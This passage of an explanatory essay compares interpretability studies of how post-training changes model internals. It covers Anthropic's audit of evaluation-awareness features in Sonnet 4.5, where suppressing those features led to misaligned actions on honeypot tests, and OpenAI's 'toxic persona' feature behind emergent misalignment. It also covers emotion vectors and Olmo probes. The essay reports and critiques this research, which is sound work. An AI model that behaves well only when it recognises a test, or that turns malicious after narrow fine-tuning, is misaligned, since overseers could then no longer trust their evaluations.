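| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic concludes that the model came to represent such scenarios more strongly as artificial. This is part of evaluation awareness, in which a model represents or describes its situation as a test. Over the same period, the model also wrote more often in its answers that a scenario looked like a test. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

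The table supports this conclusion unevenly. Only the feature for fake or suspicious content is in the top ten on all four tests. The feature for sexual roleplay rose the most on the financial scenarios but has no obvious connection with testing. The lists also include features for Japanese characters and for colons after field names in computer data, so someone had to decide which labels mattered. The honeypots also closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so some of the increase on them may reflect familiarity with this type of scenario.

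The comparison datasets help narrow down where the change took place. Feature activations hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the features that changed there mostly represented the chat format, such as the colon after "Human". Some features also became less active. On the honeypots and similar tests, one of these represented mystical and often harmful AI characters, and its decrease is consistent with a real improvement in the model's behaviour.

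### What "stable" means in the system card

A shared dictionary is useful only if it describes both snapshots. Anthropic checked this and found that reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable across snapshots, meaning the dictionary reproduced the activations about equally well and used about as many features per token.

This check is reasonable, but it doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning. A feature could be active on invented company names in the early snapshot and on any contrived scenario in the final one, while the error and the number of active features stayed the same. The check can also miss a new concept. If post-training created a direction after the snapshot used to train the dictionary, the dictionary would have no entry for it. The direction's contribution would go into the error or be spread over other features, and for a rare concept the average error would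 barely change.

In one of the audit's more reassuring results, none of the features that changed during training appeared to be about deception or secrecy. But the result would have been the same if the dictionary had no features for those concepts, and Anthropic cautions that its experiments were far from airtight.

The researchers also compared the models' outputs with a method called logit diff amplification, which doesn't depend on a dictionary. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method exaggerates the difference between two models:

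amplified = final + α · (final − earlier)

With α = 0, the amplified model is the same as the final model, and with α = −1, it is the same as the earlier one. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, one of which calls the scenario a test, and the probability of that beginning is 1 per cent in the earlier model and 5 per cent in the final one. With α = 1, the amplified model would begin that way about 22 per cent of the time. Amplification thus makes rare changes common enough to notice in a small sample.

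Anthropic used both the earlier snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the "earlier" model. On the honeypots, amplification made remarks about testing more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. This is separate evidence for the feature results. But the amplified model is an extrapolation, and outsiders can't build it because that requires both models' logits for every token.

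### Suppressing the features

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers steered the final model away from them. They used 14 vectors: the four features above, six more found less systematically, and four differences between pairs of short prompts. One pair consists of a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and another announcing a real one.

Without steering, the model described more than 80 per cent of the 100 honeypots as possible tests and took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the vectors reduced these remarks. With some vectors suppressed, the model also took misaligned actions, usually in 5 per cent of cases or fewer and at most in 8 to 9 per cent. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. This reduced remarks about testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned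 actions in about 11 per cent of these scenarios without steering.

With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8 or 9 per cent is compatible with true rates from about 4 to 16 per cent, and the highest of many results tends to overstate the effect. But none of the ten random features produced any misaligned actions, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain what the selected features did. This control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic matched the length of the random features to that of the selected features, not to that of these vectors.

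The effect also depended on the test. On 50 research sabotage prompts, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. On the financial scenarios, where the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10 per cent of the time, misaligned actions stayed at zero.

The researchers also repeated the experiment on an earlier training snapshot, which referred to testing in its outputs less often than the final model and already misbehaved occasionally. When they suppressed the same kinds of vectors in it, misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, in some cases above the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness, which it could not have inferred by comparing only finished models.

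Steering shows what happens when someone changes a feature, but the feature may vary too little in normal use to matter. To check this, the researchers collected ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots and tested whether the features predicted which answers would be misaligned. They used the early snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't remark on testing. Among answers without such a remark, the four features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. The features did even worse when the researchers read them from the prompt alone.

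Anthropic considers it likely that the fake-content feature's increase during training caused part of the fall in misaligned behaviour, because suppressing the feature makes misbehaviour more common. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers chose the steering strength to produce visible effects, and it may greatly exceed the change that occurred in training. A more direct test would lower the feature in the final model only to its level in the early snapshot on the same prompt. If misaligned actions returned, that would be much stronger evidence that the increase caused the improvement.

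### The same emotion vectors before and after

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained checkpoint in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues). The paper studies how the model represents emotions such as calm, desperation and pride.

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most. The resulting vectors affect the finished model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the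 "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

To compare the model before and after post-training, Sofroniew and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same prompts. Some were neutral questions, and others were emotionally charged, such as a message from a user who has stopped seeing other people because only the AI understands them. For each prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. This gave each checkpoint a profile of emotion scores for each type of prompt.

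The base model's profile correlated with the final model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The researchers also calculated each emotion's shift by subtracting its base score from its final score. The shifts on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on the challenging ones. Scores rose for emotions such as brooding, reflective and gloomy, and fell for playful, enthusiastic and spiteful.

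Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserved the base model's pattern and changed it in much the same way in every context. "Largely" somewhat overstates the similarity for the challenging prompts, where a correlation of 0.67 means that the base scores account for only about 45 per cent of the variation in the final ones. Correlation, like cosine similarity, ignores any change that scales all the values equally.

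Post-training may have added one fixed vector to every activation at that colon. This would explain the correlation of 0.90, because the shifts would be almost the same whatever the user had written. The vector could represent a more restrained assistant, which is how the researchers interpret the result, but it could also include changes in how the model processes the chat format. One reason to consider this is that, according to the system card, most of the largest changes between snapshots on ordinary chat questions were in features for the format. Running both checkpoints on stories without an assistant would help separate these effects. If gloomy scores rose there as well, the change would not be specific to the assistant.

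### The assumption that directions kept their meaning

All of these scores depend on one set of vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues assume the vectors keep their meaning across post-training, and they didn't try to measure whether the emotion directions had moved. They consider the assumption consistent with their own results and with the system card's finding that representations are stable.

The assumption could affect the results. Suppose the final model represents gloom along v, the base model represents it along a different direction u, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.8. If a prompt evokes gloom with a strength of 1 in both models, the final model scores 1 when measured along v and the base model scores 0.8. Post-training would seem to have made the response to this prompt 25 per cent gloomier, although only the direction had changed.

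A turn like this would tend to make every emotion that a prompt evokes look stronger in the final model, because the vectors come from that model. But playful and enthusiastic scores fell, so the turn can't account for the whole result unless the directions for different emotions also turned towards one another. The study's general pattern is therefore more reliable than the size of any particular shift.

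The system card's check compared snapshots taken during post-training, so it is evidence that a dictionary still works between an early and a late stage of that process. The emotion study depends on the assumption that its vectors work across the earlier transition from pretrained model to assistant, which the check didn't cover. Anthropic could test this assumption by running the base model on the stories it already has, computing a second set of vectors, and comparing each with its counterpart. The researchers could then score both checkpoints with both sets. If the shifts looked similar with either set, the assumption would no longer matter much.

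### A pretrained model that already answers as Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues also print sample replies from the two checkpoints. When asked how it feels that Anthropic might retire it, the model labelled "pretrained" describes itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". In another reply, it tells a lonely user that it values their conversations but is concerned about the user's isolation.

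A model trained only to continue text might produce such replies for several reasons. The prompt about retirement mentions Anthropic and marks where the assistant's reply begins, and by 2025 the web contained many conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, the pretraining data also included text from paid contractors, data from Claude users who had agreed to its use, and data generated inside the company. Anthropic doesn't state how much of this was dialogue with an assistant.

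The emotion study therefore measures only what changed after the model could already play Claude. As with any base model that has learned from assistant text, the total effect of assistant training may differ from the published shift, and for some emotions it could have the opposite sign. The early replies are more cheerful and flattering than the later ones, so pretraining on older assistants' conversations may have made the model more enthusiastic, and post-training may have reversed this.

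The comparison is also easier to interpret because both checkpoints answer in the role of the assistant, so the researchers compared similar situations. If the base model had continued the prompt with a second question from the user, the activation at the colon would have reflected a different task. The base checkpoint is a good baseline for studying how post-training changed the assistant role, but researchers studying how a text predictor first acquired that role would need an earlier checkpoint or a model pretrained without assistant text.

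Sofroniew and colleagues also had the base model choose between the activities. Its preferences correlated strongly with those of the final model, except on misaligned and unsafe tasks, which the final model consistently ranked lower. Much of what looks like the assistant's taste was therefore in place before post-training, whether it came from human writing or from earlier assistants.

### OpenAI's dictionary from the GPT-4o base

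Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a pretrained checkpoint differently in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text. They then compared the fully post-trained GPT-4o with the same model after brief additional training on incorrect answers. The study shows how a few thousand bad examples changed an assistant. It did not compare the base model with the post-trained assistant, so it does not measure the effects of OpenAI's own post-training.

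The search for relevant features went in steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked all the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For these, they tried a range of strengths, allowed at most 10 per cent of the answers to be incoherent, and settled on the ten strongest features.

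The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestrained character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. The average change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. In mixtures of good and bad training data, its activation rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, a level at which the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

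A dictionary from the base model is good evidence of this feature's origin, because the autoencoder learned the feature from the base model's activations. The base model must therefore already have had a direction for it. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some malicious, and that the bad examples make one of these more active. Their data support this proposal much better than a comparison of two finished models could.

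However, such a dictionary can't contain a feature that arose only in post-training. If OpenAI's training of the assistant had created a new direction that also affects emergent misalignment, the ranking would not have listed it. Wang and colleagues expected this to matter little in their own case, because a short period of fine-tuning leaves most representations unchanged. They warn that longer and broader training may require crosscoders.

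OpenAI's researchers also had a version of GPT-4o that was post-trained to answer every request, without examples of refusals. After fine-tuning on bad answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Both experiments compared the models' behaviour. With a small addition, running the GPT-4o base model on the same 44 prompts and reporting how active the toxic persona feature was, they could have shown whether OpenAI's post-training had made the feature less active before the fine-tuning on bad answers.

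The three studies differ in what they compared and in where their directions came from:

| Study | Before | After | Source of the features or vectors | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 audit | Early post-training snapshot | Final model | A post-training snapshot | Changes before the first snapshot |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Pretrained model | Final model | Stories read by the final model | Directions that moved |
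| Wang and colleagues | Finished GPT-4o | GPT-4o after narrow fine-tuning | The GPT-4o base | Features created by post-training |

None of these comparisons used features learned from both the pretrained model and the finished assistant. Minder and colleagues used such features to compare the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which are both public, so anyone can check the result.

### The first stage of post-training in open models

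Whether the blind spots matter depends on when representations change. Open models with a checkpoint for every stage provide some evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) is the most relevant source, because it studies the concept that Anthropic examined in Sonnet 4.5, but in models that others can download. Two of these are Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a base checkpoint and snapshots after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reasoning training.

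The developers built a direction from the last-token activations on 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as a request from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. They then tested whether the direction separated questions in a public honesty benchmark from messages that real users sent to a chatbot.

The direction already separated the two to some extent in the base models. The separation was clearly better after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. The direction itself also changed mainly at this first step. Its cosine between any two of the three post-trained snapshots was at least 0.998 (an angle of less than 4°), but between the base and any later snapshot it was only about 0.72 (44°) in the smaller model and 0.83 (34°) in the larger one.

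In Olmo 3, a researcher who compared only post-trained snapshots would have found the direction almost perfectly stable, and would have been wrong to extend that finding back to the base. Sofroniew and colleagues cite this kind of evidence for their assumption in the emotion study. However, evaluation awareness isn't an emotion, and Sonnet 4.5 may behave differently. Heidari and colleagues also formatted the prompts with each model's chat template, which may have been unfamiliar to the base models, so part of the change in direction could come from the format. Still, a cosine of 0.72 would make a response of equal strength look almost 40 per cent stronger in the final model than in the base.

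Their other results broadly agree with the audit of Sonnet 4.5. After supervised fine-tuning, remarks about being tested rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent of answers in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent in the larger. Steering towards the evaluation side of the direction generally increased such remarks, but the direction barely predicted which prompts would produce them. The correlation was below 0.19 in all the models, and in most it was no higher than with a random direction. Anthropic had found similarly weak prediction for misaligned actions.

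Some of the evidence from Olmo is weaker than it first appears. Heidari and colleagues say in their abstract that the effect of steering grows at every stage of training, but this is true of the 7B model and not the 32B model. In the 32B model, steering affected the base most and the next two stages less, and its effect grew again only in the reasoning model. The count of remarks also depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that graded the answers. With a looser scale, the grader scored 57 to 67 per cent of the post-trained models' answers above zero. In a sample of 80 answers that only the looser scale rated as highly aware, just four explicitly mentioned evaluation. The rest mostly discussed the role that the prompt had assigned.

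The direction may also reflect differences in subject, style and length between the benchmark questions and the chatbot messages. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make it unlikely that these differences dominate, which may be right for most of the models. But in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a version of the probe that averages over all tokens put honesty questions on the opposite side from the mathematics and trivia benchmarks used to set its threshold. If the direction represented "this is a test", both should fall on the same side.

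Other studies of open models also find large changes at the first stage of post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from earlier in its prompt and whether a probe could read that information from the activations. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 49 and 48 after the next two stages. According to the study, these results don't establish when the underlying representation formed, since later training may only have made it easier for the probe to read.

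A later stage of post-training can matter more than the first. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model can report that someone has added a vector to its activations. The score is the rate of correct reports minus the rate of false alarms, so guessing gives zero. OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after preference training. When the researchers applied preference training to the Gemma 3 27B base model, it scored only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own post-trained version, so other parts of Google's post-training probably contribute too.

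The timing of the early snapshot therefore matters a great deal for the audit of Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic saved it after supervised fine-tuning, the comparison could have missed the stage at which evaluation awareness changed most in Olmo. Anthropic's interpretation allows for this, since it suggests that the model may have been able to recognize tests near the start of post-training and that later training made this recognition more prominent. A snapshot from before any post-training would have shown how much evaluation awareness the model had at the start.

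### Who can check the results

Developers decide which of these comparisons to run and which to publish. A company could compare checkpoints for hundreds of concepts and report only the few with a clear or reassuring result, and outsiders couldn't tell how many others there were. The published studies do include results that seem unflattering to the developers. Anthropic reported that part of its new model's good behaviour in tests depended on representations of the tests as artificial, and OpenAI showed how easily additional training could make GPT-4o malicious. But readers have to trust the developers' choice of snapshots, features and steering strengths. Anthropic acknowledges that it tuned the steering strengths ad hoc.

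Even with complete publication, some of the differences between two checkpoints may be accidents of a particular training run, because both Anthropic studies describe one run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) argues for comparing such differences with the variation between repeated runs. It also gives a reason to insist on a base checkpoint. In both model families it examined, the base largely determined how concentrated the activations were, and in Gemma 2 2B the change from base to assistant was only about a tenth of the level itself. Anyone who measured only the finished model could have mistaken this inherited level for an effect of reinforcement learning. Repeating the post-training of a frontier model would be expensive, but a developer could repeat it on a smaller model and report how much the features vary.

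Outsiders get some access before a release. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute and to Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. According to the system card, the institute found that, when prompted, the model was not especially good at recognizing tests compared with earlier models. This is independent evidence about the model's behaviour, but not about its earlier checkpoints.

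Behavioural tests also become less informative as models comment more often on being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable. Comparing internals could help most in such a case, but only the developer could have done it.

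Anthropic has tried another form of outside scrutiny, inviting experts from several fields to comment on a report (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, was published by Anthropic in July 2026 and covers middle-layer representations whose content a model can put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, two of the invited experts, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), recount several exchanges with one of the report's researchers in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to the two experts' queries. They marked the passages of their commentary that discuss findings from after their first draft.

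Reviewers who can influence the experiments are more useful than readers who see only the final text, because they can ask for a missing control and the developer can run it within days. But the developer still runs the experiment and reports the result, so this is closer to peer review than to replication. A stronger arrangement would let outsiders submit their own prompts and code, which the developer would run on the pretrained model, several dated snapshots and the final model. The developer could return average activations or probe scores without releasing weights. For the emotion study, the 171 cosines between base and final vectors would be enough to test its main assumption.

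Until then, outsiders can test the methods on other models, as they already have for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the behaviour in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In their emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues cite a similar result from Wu and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders on other models and also found that emotion features are arranged by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. But that result is about how a model arranges emotions, not how post-training changes them.

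The Olmo 3 checkpoints suit the missing test because anyone can compute emotion vectors on the base model and each later snapshot. If these vectors barely changed direction between the base and the assistant, the assumption behind the Sonnet 4.5 comparison would become more plausible. If they changed as much as the evaluation direction did, the published shifts for Sonnet 4.5 would need to be recalculated with vectors from its own base, which only Anthropic could do.
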